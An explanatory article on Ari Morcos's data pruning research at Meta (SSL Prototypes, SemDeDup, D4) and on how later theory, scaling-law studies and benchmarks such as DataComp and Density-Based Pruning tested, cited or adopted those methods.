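# The influence of Ari Morcos's data pruning work on research into AI training data

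## How the three Meta papers choose which training data to drop

Data pruning is the removal of examples from a training set before a model is trained on it. Three papers from FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory, proposed ways to choose which examples to keep. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) introduced SSL Prototypes, which drops the most typical images. *SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) targeted near-copies that ordinary duplicate filters miss. *D4* (Tirumala, Simig and colleagues, 2023) combined the two methods and applied them to the web text used to train language models.

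Ari Morcos is the only person who co-wrote all three papers. According to a conference biography, AI Engineer's *Ari Morcos*, he earned a doctorate in neurobiology at Harvard in 2016 and worked at DeepMind until 2018, then joined FAIR. He now runs DatologyAI, a company that selects and improves training data.

Morcos did his data pruning work with other researchers. Ben Sorscher and Robert Geirhos were equal first authors of the 2022 paper, and Morcos shared senior authorship with Surya Ganguli, a professor of applied physics at Stanford. Amro Abbas led SemDeDup, which Ganguli also coauthored. Kushal Tirumala and Daniel Simig led D4 as equals. Ganguli is named in D4's acknowledgements but is not an author.

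### Scaling laws and the earlier scores

A neural scaling law describes the observation that a model's error falls as a power of the amount of data, parameters or compute. For data it has the form L ≈ P^(−ν), where L is the loss on test examples, P is the number of training examples, and ν is usually small. Sorscher and colleagues give an example in which reducing a model's error from 3% to 2% might take ten times as much data, compute or energy, which corresponds to a ν of about 0.18. For one large language model, ν was 0.095, and ten times as much text lowered the loss only from about 3.4 to 2.8.

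The paper argues that most of a large random sample is redundant because it resembles what the model has already seen, so each further example teaches the model less. If researchers could rank examples by how much removing them would hurt the model's performance, they could drop the least useful first, and error might fall much faster with each example kept. The paper argues that this decay could be exponential, based on a mathematical model of a simple classifier. The score used to rank examples is called a pruning metric, and the practical question is how to find a good one.

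Several ways to score training examples already existed. Toneva and colleagues noticed in 2019 that a network learns some images early and never gets them wrong again, while it repeatedly learns and forgets others. Their forgetting score measures this, and the images the network never forgets are dropped. EL2N, which Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite published in 2021, is quicker to compute. It averages the size of the errors that about ten networks make on each example after about ten epochs (passes through the data). By keeping the examples with the largest errors, the three researchers could train on half of CIFAR-10, a small image collection, with no loss of accuracy. Both scores need a label for every image.

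In 2019, Birodkar, Mobahi and Bengio used clustering to look for semantic redundancy in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, and discarded 10% of the dataset without hurting accuracy. Their method is probably the closest ancestor of the Meta methods. This makes the Meta papers' influence harder to trace, because a later team that clusters its images and thins out the clusters could have got the idea from either source.

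The usual tool for deduplicating text was MinHash, which finds near-identical documents by their shared word sequences. Broder described it in 1997, and by 2021 Lee and colleagues had used it to remove further duplicates from C4, a large collection of web text, without reducing model performance. MinHash compares words, so it misses documents that have the same meaning but different wording.

### SSL Prototypes

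"SSL" stands for self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from the structure of the data without human labels. The method depends on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained model uses to represent images or text. Similar items have embeddings that are close together.

1. Pass every image through a self-supervised model (SWaV, in the paper) and store its embedding.
2. Group the embeddings into k clusters with the k-means algorithm. The default is k = 1,000, the number of ImageNet classes.
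3. Measure the cosine distance from each image to its nearest cluster centroid, the average point of a cluster.
4. Drop the images closest to their centroids until the desired kept fraction remains, and train a new model on the rest.

An image near a centroid is typical, with many others like it. In the black swan class, pruning first removes nearly interchangeable pictures of black swans, and the images it keeps look like oddities. The number of clusters has little effect across a wide range. With 80% of ImageNet kept, accuracy stayed between 90.3% and 90.6% for most settings from 200 to 10,000 clusters, though two fell slightly below 90%. Accuracy dropped to 88.4% with a single cluster and 88.7% with 50,000.

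Sorscher and colleagues then compared ten metrics on ImageNet, eight from earlier work and two of their own. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network at the time, on the images each metric selected. Most of the older metrics had looked good on small datasets but scaled poorly, and only a few could match full-data accuracy with 80% of the images. The best of them was memorization, which estimates how much including an image in the training set raises a model's chance of labelling it correctly, but it requires an extremely large amount of computation. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the percentage of test images whose true label is among the model's five best guesses. Training on all the data gave 90.85%.

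| Kept fraction | SSL Prototypes | Memorization | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.25 | 90.21 | 89.82 |
| 80% | 90.47 | 90.66 | 89.88 |
| 70% | 89.46 | 89.84 | 89.11 |
| 60% | 88.55 | 89.03 | 88.21 |

So about 20% of ImageNet could be dropped without a clear loss. The gap of 0.38 points to the full-data result is smaller than the variation between repeated trainings of the same model, where two standard deviations are 0.54 points. But the gains over random choice are also small, at 0.58 points with 80% of the data kept and 0.34 with 60%, perhaps partly because ImageNet's makers had already filtered out many uninformative pictures. Chitta and colleagues had reached the same 20% figure in 2021, using labels and a large ensemble of networks. SSL Prototypes reached it without labels and with a fraction of the computation, which made it a candidate for the huge unlabelled collections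 behind modern models.

Every metric in the benchmark also made class sizes more unequal. In some classes almost all images score as easy, and in others almost all score as hard, so pruning by score alone can nearly empty a class. The researchers therefore made each class keep at least half the images it would have kept if all classes had been pruned equally. For example, if equal pruning would leave a class 1,000 images, it keeps at least 500. They call this balancing essential, but it needs class labels, so they used labels even when testing the label-free metric, SSL Prototypes. Side experiments suggest that SSL Prototypes could do without balancing when pruning is mild, with scores between 90.1 and 90.6 when 80% of the data was kept. In general, though, the metrics gave worse results without balancing.

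Computing embeddings for a whole collection may take more compute than pruning saves in a single training run. The paper therefore proposes "foundation datasets", large collections that someone prunes once and publishes for many teams to train on. Morcos made the same argument on Reddit when a reader asked about the overhead of the extra model, as InfoQ's *Meta Develops Dataset Pruning Technique for Scaling AI Training* reported. Abbas and colleagues repeated the proposal a year later.

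### SemDeDup

Abbas and colleagues moved from ImageNet, which is small and tidy compared with the web, to LAION-440M, a filtered collection of 440 million captioned images. They also targeted a narrower kind of redundancy. SSL Prototypes targets redundancy in a broad sense, such as photographs of two different golden retrievers in different parks. SemDeDup targets semantic duplicates, which have nearly the same content but don't match pixel for pixel or word for word. Typical cases are the same product photograph with different margins on several shop sites, or two sentences that differ only by a few synonyms.

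1. Embed every item with an existing model: CLIP, which relates images to captions, for pictures, or OPT, Meta's open language model, for text.
2. Cluster the embeddings with k-means, into 50,000 clusters for LAION-440M and 11,000 for C4.
3. Within each cluster, compare every pair, and treat two items as duplicates if their cosine similarity is at least 1 − ε. A larger ε means a looser idea of sameness and a smaller remaining dataset.
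4. From each group of duplicates keep the item least similar to the centroid, and delete the rest.

The last choice turned out not to matter. Keeping a random member of each group gave the same ImageNet accuracy.

Clustering reduces the number of comparisons. Comparing all n items with one another takes on the order of n² comparisons, about 1.9 × 10^17 for LAION-440M. With k equal clusters, each holds n/k items and needs (n/k)² comparisons, so the total falls to n²/k. For 50,000 clusters, that is 3.9 × 10^12. SemDeDup reports about 4.6 × 10^12, possibly because its clusters are unequal, which always raises the total. Either figure is a reduction by a factor of at least forty thousand. The method misses duplicates that fall in different clusters, because it never compares them. SemDeDup estimates that it still caught about 95% of duplicates when it kept 63% of the data, and 89% when it kept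 40%. The procedure took about 110 GPU hours, compared with 11,541 to train a CLIP model on the full set.

LAION-440M contained many copies. One cluster held about 307,000 images of the European Union flag, and another held about 318,000 copies of an "image not found" icon. Abbas and colleagues trained CLIP models on the full dataset and on pruned versions of it for 32 epochs each, so training on less data took less time. They then measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, which is accuracy without any training on ImageNet's labels. The model trained on all the data scored 68.74%. Removing 37% of the data barely changed the score (68.66%), and removing 50% lowered it to 68.27% while halving the training time. Removing 40% at random lowered the score by more than two and a half points.

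The average score across 24 tasks rose from 54.1% to 55.7% when 37% of the data was removed. About 0.6 points of that rise came from a 15-point jump on one task, recognizing handwritten digits, but scores improved on 16 of the 24 tasks.

SemDeDup found less to remove in the text dataset C4 than in LAION, because C4's makers had already deleted repeated three-sentence passages. Most of what it found was templated text, with a place name or a personal name changed from page to page. Language models of 125 million parameters matched the full-data result with 10–15% less compute, but only if they trained on the pruned text more than once. When each removed about 4% of the data, SemDeDup and Lee and colleagues' MinHash-based filter performed about the same. The large savings on LAION therefore owe a good deal to how much duplication it contained, and a team with a well-cleaned corpus should expect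 much smaller savings.

### D4

Tirumala and colleagues began by looking at clusters of web pages. Many of the densest clusters contained pages that software had filled in from a single template, such as Nike advertisements, hotel listings and entries for suspended Californian companies. MinHash had not removed them. These pages make SSL Prototypes less effective because k-means forms many of its clusters around templates, leaving fewer for real topics. A page's distance to its centroid then reflects boilerplate as much as subject matter.

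D4, for Document De-Duplication and Diversification, deals with this by running SemDeDup on the whole collection, clustering the surviving documents again, and then applying SSL Prototypes to the new clusters. When SSL Prototypes used the old clusters instead, perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, was significantly worse. Re-clustering also removed most of the very tight clusters.

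The overall fraction of documents kept, R, is the product of the fractions kept at the two pruning steps. D4 fixes SemDeDup's fraction at 0.75, so for an R of 0.25, SSL Prototypes must keep one third of what remains (0.75 × 1/3 = 0.25). A collection of 600 million documents, roughly the size of the one used in D4, would shrink to 450 million and then to 150 million.

In the main experiments, every model trained on the same number of tokens (word pieces) regardless of R, so an R of 0.25 meant choosing from a source four times as large as the training set. D4 then needs less computation but more raw text, which suits a laboratory with plenty of text and limited computing power. The largest test trained OPT models with 6.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The model trained on D4's selection matched the final perplexity of the model trained on random text after 20% fewer updates, and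 at the end of training it was about 2 points more accurate on average across 16 language tasks.

Training on the selected data saved about 4,300 GPU hours. Embedding 400 billion tokens to make the selection took 888, so the net saving was 3,412. If 4,300 hours were a fifth of the full run, the net saving was about 16% rather than 20%, though a second model trained on the same selection would not need the embedding step again. The comparison at 6.7 billion parameters used one run per condition, and that size was modest even in 2023.

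D4's baseline was web text deduplicated using MinHash with lenient default settings. It used 20 hashes per document, whereas Lee and colleagues had used 9,000. D4 concedes that stricter MinHash might have removed more of the templates and made the SemDeDup step less necessary. Some of D4's gain may therefore be due to the baseline's weak deduplication.

Pruning with D4 worsened perplexity on held-out web text, including C4's own validation set, but improved it on average for books, encyclopedia articles and other material. The D4 paper attributes the worse web results to held-out pages lying very close to training pages, often in the dense regions that D4 thins out. The pruned training set therefore has fewer pages similar to those the model would otherwise predict easily. Across the paper's 1.3-billion-parameter runs, better web-text perplexity tended to go with slightly lower accuracy on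 the language tasks, while perplexity on a set of instructions with answers tracked accuracy better. That is a reasonable case for giving web-text perplexity less weight, but whether D4 counts as an improvement depends on accepting it.

Tirumala and colleagues also tested what to do when text runs out. Language models at the time were usually trained on each document once, and earlier studies had generally found repeated text worse than new text. They trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 40 billion tokens in three ways. One pass over random text gave a perplexity of 16.27 on the non-web validation sets. Two passes over a random half gave a worse result, 16.39, as expected, but two passes over a half selected by D4 gave 16.10. Repeating well-chosen text therefore worked better than using new random text. The advantage lasted for roughly two epochs and had become a disadvantage by about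 five. New text selected by D4 usually did as well as repeated text or better.

### Citing, testing and adopting

All of these results come from the models of 2022 and 2023, and whether anyone else acted on them is a separate question. A citation is weak evidence that someone did, because citing a result doesn't require running any code. Abbas and colleagues, for example, cite the 2022 scaling result in their introduction as a reason to look for better data. Testing a method takes more commitment, but it can end in rejection. Tirumala and colleagues found that SSL Prototypes alone helped on web text, but that D4 usually helped more. Adoption means using a method as a working part of a new system or to select data for a model one intends to use. SemDeDup was adopted in this sense when the D4 team used it "without any modifications" as their first step. But these teams shared authors, so their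 use of each other's methods is little evidence of influence on other researchers.

Other researchers were using embeddings to find duplicates before SemDeDup came out in March 2023. Abbas and colleagues point to two projects from late 2022, one by Silcock and colleagues on news articles and one by Choi and colleagues on images. Comparing embeddings is an obvious thing to try once good embeddings are free to download, so a later pipeline that does it is evidence of influence only if something ties it to these papers, such as a citation at that step, reused code or a shared author.

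## Theory and scaling-law studies on whether pruning beats a power law

The 2022 paper's boldest claim is that pruning can change the shape of a scaling law, so that error falls exponentially with the number of examples kept. A more modest gain would be a constant saving, where a pruned dataset always performs as well as a random one that is, say, 25% larger. A power law is a straight line when error and dataset size are both plotted on logarithmic scales. A constant saving only shifts that line, while a better exponent makes it steeper, which gives a larger benefit as a laboratory scales up.

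### A student learning from a teacher

Sorscher and colleagues built their theory on the perceptron, a very simple classifier that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes or no according to the sign of the sum. A "teacher" perceptron with weights T labels random inputs x, so that each label is y = sign(T · x). A "student" perceptron sees the inputs and labels and tries to recover the teacher's rule. The theory uses four quantities:

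- α_tot = P/N, the ratio of data to parameters, for P examples and N weights.
- f, the kept fraction.
- α_prune = f × α_tot, the same ratio after pruning.
- θ, the angle between the weights of the model that ranks the examples and the weights of the teacher.

The ranking model is a student trained only briefly. If its weights are J, its margin on an example is J · (yx). An example with a large positive margin is easy because it lies far on the correct side of the model's decision boundary. The smaller the margin, the harder the example. Pruning keeps the hardest fraction f of the examples, and a new student trains only on those. The researchers used methods from statistical physics to derive the new student's test error from α_tot, f and θ. The result is exact for very large P and N, provided the ranking model behaves like a random vector at angle θ to the teacher.

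When the ranking is perfect (θ = 0), the theory makes three predictions:

1. With plentiful data, it is best to keep the hard examples. With scarce data, keeping them is worse than choosing at random, and it is best to keep the easy ones, which convey the rough position of the boundary.
2. If f stays fixed as the dataset grows, error falls exponentially at first but then returns to the power law of random data, in proportion to 1/α_prune.
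3. If f shrinks as the dataset grows, error can keep falling at least exponentially in α_prune.

Most random examples fall far from the boundary, where they provide almost no new information to a partly trained student. Increasingly aggressive pruning keeps the information per example near one nat (about 1.4 bits) instead of letting it decay towards zero. However, the exponential scaling applies only to the examples kept. Because the fraction kept, f, keeps falling, the raw collection has to grow faster than the pruned one.

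### The limit set by an imperfect metric

A ranking model 10 degrees from the teacher disagrees with it on about one input in 18, and at 20 degrees on one in nine, so some of the examples it ranks as hard are far from the teacher's boundary and not very informative. In the theory, when data is abundant, pruning gives no further gain once less than 24% of the examples are kept at 10 degrees, or less than 46% at 20 degrees.

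Once f reaches its floor, it is effectively fixed, and scaling returns to the ordinary power law. An imperfect metric therefore gives exponential improvement for a while, then a constant saving. This is probably the paper's most important result for anyone hoping to use the method, since every practical metric is imperfect. It is also hard to apply, because real photographs have no known teacher against which to measure the angle.

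Sorscher and colleagues did see the effect in a neural network trained on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos. Error on the pruned data stayed above a power-law floor when the ranking network had trained for only 4 epochs, but not when it had trained for 40.

### What the image experiments can establish

The researchers tested all three predictions by training ResNets on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet while varying the initial dataset size and the fraction of data kept. They ranked examples by EL2N for SVHN and CIFAR-10 and by memorization for ImageNet. The results matched the predictions, including the switch from easy to hard examples on CIFAR-10, and error fell faster than a power law when the initial dataset was large. Fine-tuning allowed the most pruning. An image model pretrained on a larger ImageNet collection did as well when fine-tuned on 10% of CIFAR-10 as on all of it.

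A single power law doesn't fit the pruned results in these curves over the range tested. However, the curves can't establish that the decline stays exponential, because the theory predicts that it will start exponential and then become a power law whenever the metric is imperfect. Each curve also comes from a collection of fixed size and must rejoin the unpruned curve when f reaches 1, so extending the steep part requires a larger collection. For SVHN, the researchers subtracted an assumed error floor of 1.1% to make the power law visible, and the apparent slope is sensitive to that choice.

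The main scaling tests also used metrics that need labels. The clearest result for SSL Prototypes, a label-free metric, is a single point at 80% of ImageNet, which shows a constant saving in data.

### Whether scores fail when little data is kept

Exponential scaling requires keeping only a small fraction of the data, and many pruning methods had done badly under that condition. Guo and colleagues found in 2022 that random selection beat most of them when 30% of the data or less remained. In *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023), Ayed and Hayou offered a mathematical explanation that covers any method that scores each example separately and keeps those with the best scores. They count the approach in the 2022 paper Morcos co-wrote as one of these methods.

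They call a pruning method valid if, as the original dataset grows without limit, the model trained on pruned data becomes as good as the best model of its type. They call it consistent if the average loss on the pruned set approaches the average loss on the whole population, whatever the model's weights. Consistency guarantees validity, and random pruning is consistent. Pruning by score changes the mix of examples, so the weights that best fit the pruned set may differ from those that best fit the population. Collecting more data doesn't fix this, because the same filter skews the new data too. Their logistic-regression example used GraNd, a score from the same 2021 paper as EL2N. When they kept only a small fraction of the data, the performance gap barely narrowed as the dataset grew.

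The 2022 theory had anticipated part of this. It predicted that keeping hard examples can be worse than random choice when data is scarce, and that pruning is useful only above a minimum fraction of data kept. The 30% threshold falls between the minimums for angles of 10 and 20 degrees. Ayed and Hayou acknowledge that Sorscher and colleagues had called for better metrics.

But the perceptron theory leaves out the failure that Ayed and Hayou describe. In the theory, the teacher labels every example correctly and the student can match the teacher exactly, so the teacher's weights fit any subset of the data, however skewed. Real models rarely fit their data that well. When they don't, heavy pruning can do lasting harm, whereas in the perceptron theory, pruning with a poor ranking merely stops helping when data is abundant. The objection is therefore serious for the claim of exponential scaling,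 but it has little bearing on dropping a fifth of ImageNet.

As a partial remedy, Ayed and Hayou choose 90% of the retained examples by best score and 10% at random, then correct for the skew. This worked on toy datasets and looked promising on images, but they don't claim that it reliably beats random pruning or that it beats the power law.

### Hard or easy examples

*Why Less Is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2026) is the most direct extension of the 2022 theory. It treats the 2022 pruning rule as one case of a broader model in which training labels can be wrong. One set of weights defines the true labels, another produces the training labels, and a third, the "oracle", is used to select which examples to keep. Selection can depend on difficulty alone, as in the 2022 theory, or also require that an example's label match the oracle's. For both rules, the paper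 derives an exact formula for test error as the number of examples and the number of input dimensions grow in a fixed ratio.

With abundant data and an excellent oracle, the best way to prune to a given fraction is to keep the hard examples if the labels are accurate and the easy ones if they are poor. In simulations with 100 or 5,000 examples and accurate or poor labels, keeping the hard examples beat using the full dataset only when there were 5,000 examples and the labels were accurate. The full dataset gave the best results in the other three combinations.

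Dohmatob and colleagues then used a model to label ImageNet pictures and choose among them. Keeping easy pictures worked better when the model had trained on 160,000 images, and keeping hard ones worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million. This fits their theory but also fits the 2022 prediction about scarce data, since the smaller training set also produced the worse labeller.

The paper applies the same idea to language models that solve competition mathematics problems. In published results, training on 1,000 curated examples gave a score of 56.7%, compared with 53.3% for the full set of 59,000 they were drawn from. On the hardest questions, training on a million examples gave 64.9%, while training on 1,000 gave only 28.4%. Dohmatob and colleagues suggest that the base model is a strong labeller for most problems and a weak one for the hardest. This after-the-fact explanation fits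 only loosely, because the paper notes that a larger model, such as DeepSeek's R1, writes the solutions in these datasets.

The work supports the 2022 view that the right choice of examples depends on circumstances. It adds no evidence that real models can scale exponentially. Its main theorems give the error for linear classifiers on idealized data, at a fixed ratio of examples to dimensions.

### Filtering for a compute budget

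A good subset is usually small, so a long training run has to repeat it. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, measured how this repetition affects CLIP models. They started with 128 million captioned images and trained for between 32 million and 640 million samples, counting each viewing of an image as one sample. A filter modelled on LAION's kept about 10% of the pool. At 128 million samples, it raised average accuracy over 18 tasks by 7.5%. Beyond 450 million samples, when the model had seen each filtered image about 35 times, training on the unfiltered pool worked better.

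To predict such reversals, Goyal and colleagues divided the pool into tenths by quality score and fitted each of the top four with the curve y = a·n^b + d, where y is the error and n the number of samples seen. A more negative b means faster learning. It was −0.18 for the best tenth and −0.10 for the fourth. They assumed that b shrinks with repetition:

b_(k+1) = b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

Here b_(k+1) applies to an image the model has already seen k times, and τ is the number of repeats that halves its value. By the fourth pass, the model learned less from the best tenth of the pool than from a first pass over the third-best tenth. According to the curves, the best share of the pool to keep for ImageNet accuracy was 10% below 100 million samples, 20% up to 350 million and 30% beyond that.

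Sorscher and colleagues advise pruning harder as the dataset grows, which seems to contradict this result because the two papers vary different things. In the 2022 theory, the raw collection grows, so a smaller fraction can still contain more examples. Goyal and colleagues hold the collection fixed and train for longer, so keeping a smaller fraction means more repetition. The best fraction to keep therefore depends on the compute available per raw example. This is consistent with D4, where the gain from repeating selected text had become a loss by about five passes.

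Goyal and colleagues cite SemDeDup as one of several filtering methods but don't test it, and they don't cite the 2022 paper. They do find a better exponent for better data, but only while there is enough good data that the model hasn't already seen many times.

### Scaling laws fitted to filtered text

For language models, the largest study of this kind is Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*. They made 23 datasets from the same web crawl by filtering, deduplicating or rewriting it, and trained more than 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters. For each dataset they fitted the formula

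L = A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β) + E

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the loss that no amount of scale removes. The choice of data changed the exponents α and β as well as the coefficients A and B. A larger exponent tended to come with a larger coefficient, which raises the loss, so one dataset could win at small scale and lose at large scale. The ranking also depended on whether compute, data or model size was the scarce resource. DCLM, a 2024 benchmark for text datasets, found rankings that held up better across scales.

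The evidence for better exponents is not firm, because the paper's fits disagree. In its list of exponents, removing exact copies raises β from 0.195 to 0.209. In the fit behind its compute comparison, the same step lowers β from 0.171 to 0.156, and E drops from 0.50 to 0.05. The paper reports a hundredfold gain in compute efficiency from this step, which kept 83% of the text. Several of its conclusions also rest on projections to the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1, which has about 50 times as many parameters as the largest model trained for the study and was trained on about 390 times as many tokens as the study's longest runs on filtered text. The crossing curves are a good reason to test a filter near the scale at which it will be used, but the hundredfold gain still needs a direct test.

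Ardalani and colleagues take little from the Meta methods, even though Ardalani and Morcos had co-written a 2023 paper on pruning code data. They deduplicate with MinHash, and none of their 23 datasets uses SSL Prototypes, SemDeDup or D4. In their 2022 paper, Sorscher and colleagues chose the subset once, before the final training run, but Ardalani and colleagues wrongly cite it as an example of pruning that adapts during training, in contrast to their own one-off filters. Their study can't test exponential scaling, because it fits a power law to every dataset.

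### What duplicates cost as models grow

In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) updated a 2022 experiment by Hernandez and colleagues on exact repeats. They used repeated documents for 10% of each model's training tokens and varied how many times each document appeared. The damage peaked at an intermediate number of repeats, about 1,400 for a model with 34 million parameters and 155 for one with 344 million. At the most damaging number of repeats, the larger model did no better than a model trained without repeats on 67% of the compute, so the repeats wasted a third of its compute. They wasted 19% of the compute for the smallest model.

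Removing the repeats would therefore save more in the larger models, at least over this tenfold range of sizes. The percentages come from a three-parameter curve fitted to six training runs, and Chudnovsky and colleagues are more confident in the peak itself. The experiment concerns exact copies, which ordinary filters already target, so it provides little evidence about SemDeDup.

*Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) is much closer to SemDeDup's subject. For each of 1,000 web documents, it compares the gradient, the change to a model's weights computed from the document, with the gradient from an altered copy such as a translation. In weak models, the gradients of a text and its translation were often no more alike than those of two unrelated English texts. In stronger models they were consistently more alike, which suggests that semantic duplicates act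 increasingly like exact ones as models improve.

Larger collections also contain more documents that closely resemble each other. The team embedded about 190 million documents from an already deduplicated collection and measured how similar each was to its nearest neighbour in samples of different sizes. Similarity rose along a predictable curve in samples of up to about a million documents, but much faster beyond ten million.

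To estimate the cost, Kazdan and colleagues trained small models on limited pools of documents and fitted a corrected scaling law:

L = L_∞(C) × (1 + a·C^β·K^(−γ))

Here C is compute, L_∞(C) is the loss with effectively unlimited unique data, and K is the effective number of distinct documents. The constants a, β and γ are fitted, and this β is not the data exponent used above. For a given K, the penalty grows with compute. The formula predicted losses to within 0.8% on average, but the repeats in these runs were exact copies, because the models were too small to recognize semantic duplicates. Using the formula to estimate the effect of semantic duplicates on a large training run is therefore an extrapolation.

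The paper supports SemDeDup's premise but does not cite it, so the similar ideas seem to have arisen independently. If the corrected law holds for large models, replacing semantic duplicates with new material would help more as compute grows, which is better than a constant saving. At most, it would bring the loss back to L_∞(C), the ordinary scaling law for unique data. Deleting duplicates without replacing them saves compute but does not change K.

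## Controlled comparisons in DataComp, DCLM and FineWeb

When two laboratories release datasets, the models they train usually differ in size, settings and training time as well as in data, so a higher score doesn't show whose data is better. To avoid this problem, three projects from 2023 and 2024 fixed the model and training recipe and changed only the data. DataComp did this for captioned images, and DCLM and FineWeb for web text. Their papers also record which earlier methods the builders tried, used or only cited.

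### DataComp's baselines

*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) released 12.8 billion captioned images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with fixed code for training CLIP models on any subset. The benchmark comes in four sizes, and at each size the model sees as many images as the pool contains, counting repeats. An entrant who keeps a quarter of the pool therefore trains on that quarter four times. Pruning saves no training compute, so it is useful only if it raises average accuracy across 38 tasks. The SemDeDup experiments had instead fixed the number of epochs.

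Of the DataComp baselines, a combination of two filters worked best. The CLIP-score filter compares the embedding of each image with that of its caption and keeps the 30% of pairs that match best. The image-based filter first drops non-English and very short captions, then groups the remaining images into 100,000 clusters. It finds the cluster nearest to each ImageNet training image and keeps everything in those clusters. About 11% of the pool passes both filters. At the largest scale, a model trained on that 11% scored 79.2% on ImageNet, compared with 72.3% for one trained on the whole pool.

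DataComp's image-based filter and SSL Prototypes both cluster image embeddings with k-means, but they use the clusters for nearly opposite purposes. The DataComp filter selects images for closeness to a target, ImageNet, and does not thin out crowded clusters. It would keep a typical photograph of a golden retriever in the middle of a cluster of golden retrievers, because ImageNet has a class for them, while SSL Prototypes would drop that photograph first.

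The citations also don't show that DataComp's baselines came from Morcos's work. Gadre and colleagues cite the 2022 paper and SemDeDup in their review of related work, where they say that the 2022 paper did not consider captioned images or larger datasets. They credit neither paper as the source of a baseline, and they ran neither method as one. They thank Abbas and Morcos, among many others, for feedback, so the two groups were in contact, but this doesn't show that DataComp adopted either method.

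### Density-Based Pruning

The direct line from SSL Prototypes leads to Density-Based Pruning (DBP), which Abbas, Rusak and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Pruning of Web-Scale Datasets Based on Complexity of Concept Clusters*, developed at Meta. Tirumala and Morcos are among the authors. In place of the 2022 paper's fixed minimum for each class or cluster, DBP works out from each cluster's shape how many images to keep:

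1. Remove semantic duplicates with SemDeDup.
2. Drop the pairs with the lowest CLIP scores. (The LAION experiments below went straight from step 1 to step 3.)
3. Cluster the remaining images and compute a complexity for each cluster j: C_j = d_inter,j × d_intra,j. Here d_inter is the average distance from the cluster's centroid to its 20 nearest neighbouring centroids, and d_intra is the average distance from the cluster's members to their own centroid.
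4. Turn the complexities into shares that add up to 1: P_j = exp(C_j/τ) / Σ exp(C_i/τ), with τ = 0.1.
5. For a target of N images, keep the P_j × N images farthest from the centroid in each cluster. If a cluster has too few, an optimizer finds the nearest feasible allocation.

A cluster with distances of 0.3 and 0.4 has a complexity of 0.12, their product, and one with distances of 0.1 and 0.2 has a complexity of 0.02. The first gets e^((0.12 − 0.02)/0.1), or about 2.7, times as many places as the second. A cluster's original size only sets an upper limit on its places, so a huge, tight cluster loses most of its members. DBP needs no class labels, and it worked best with no minimum per cluster.

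The team tested DBP on the 440-million-image LAION collection that SemDeDup had used. Every pruned model trained for 32 epochs, so training on a smaller dataset took less compute. DBP and SSL Prototypes both started from the 277 million images that remained after SemDeDup.

| Training set | Images | Training cost | ImageNet (%) | 38-task average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M (OpenCLIP's model) | 400M | 100% | 62.9 | 52.7 |
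| Full source collection | 440M | 99% | 64.1 | 53.0 |
| SemDeDup only | 277M | 69% | 64.3 | 53.1 |
| DBP | 222M | 55% | 65.2 | 53.1 |
| DBP | 166M | 42% | 65.5 | 51.6 |
| SSL Prototypes | 166M | 42% | 65.1 | 50.7 |
| DBP | 112M | 28% | 64.1 | 49.8 |
| SSL Prototypes | 112M | 28% | 62.8 | 48.6 |

The paper's main result is that DBP beat OpenCLIP's model on ImageNet, 64.1% to 62.9%, with 27.7% of the training compute. (One passage gives 65.44%, but the abstract and detailed results give 64.1%. The higher figure fits the run with 166 million images and 41.6% of the compute.) However, OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, had trained its model on a different selection from LAION. Compared with a model trained on the full collection that DBP pruned, the smallest DBP run tied on ImageNet and scored three points lower on the 38-task average. On Stanford Cars, a test of recognizing car models,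 accuracy fell from 74.7% to 55.1%. SSL Prototypes scored 60.7% at the same size, perhaps because DBP keeps so few examples from tight clusters of similar images.

The run with 222 million images is stronger evidence for DBP. It matched the full collection's average score with a little over half the training compute and gained 1.1 points on ImageNet. DBP also beat SSL Prototypes on both measures at both sizes, though each result comes from a single run.

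At DataComp's medium scale of 128 million images, the number of samples seen is the same for every entry. The strongest competing method in the DBP paper is *T-MARS* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), which masks any text in an image before computing its CLIP score, so that an image no longer scores well just because it shows the caption's words.

| Selection | Images kept | ImageNet (%) | 38-task average (%) |
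|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 128M | 17.6 | 25.8 |
| CLIP score | 38M | 27.3 | 32.8 |
| CLIP score and image-based filter | 14M | 29.7 | 32.9 |
| SemDeDup, CLIP score | 38M | 27.9 | 33.0 |
| SemDeDup, CLIP score, DBP | 19M | 32.0 | 35.4 |
| The same with a looser CLIP-score cut | 19M | 33.4 | 34.5 |
| T-MARS | 25M | 33.0 | 36.1 |

T-MARS and DBP both beat DataComp's best baseline, but neither clearly beat the other. The DBP version with the best ImageNet result scored 0.35 points higher than T-MARS on ImageNet, but its average score was 1.6 points lower. The DBP version with the stricter cut had an average score about 0.75 points below that of T-MARS.

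The steps leading up to DBP are more informative than the comparison with T-MARS. Adding SemDeDup before the CLIP-score filter gained 0.6 points on ImageNet and 0.2 on the average, which is close to nothing. Using DBP to halve the same 38 million images gained another 4.1 and 2.3 points. This is the best evidence from a fixed recipe that dropping typical images can improve a model as well as shorten its training. SemDeDup still helped, because DBP without it did about a point worse on ImageNet at the smaller of two sizes. Without deduplication, k-means formed clusters around the copies, much as it formed them around web templates in the D4 work.

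In all of this work, the people who adopted and developed the Meta methods had helped to invent them.

### An outside test of SemDeDup

*FairDeDup* (Slyman, Lee and colleagues, 2024) independently supports SemDeDup's main claim. The researchers, from Oregon State University and Adobe, trained one CLIP model on the 375 million LAION-400M images still available and another on the half that SemDeDup kept, both for 16 epochs. Top-5 accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 89.9% to 89.7%, and scores on five other standard tests changed by similarly small amounts.

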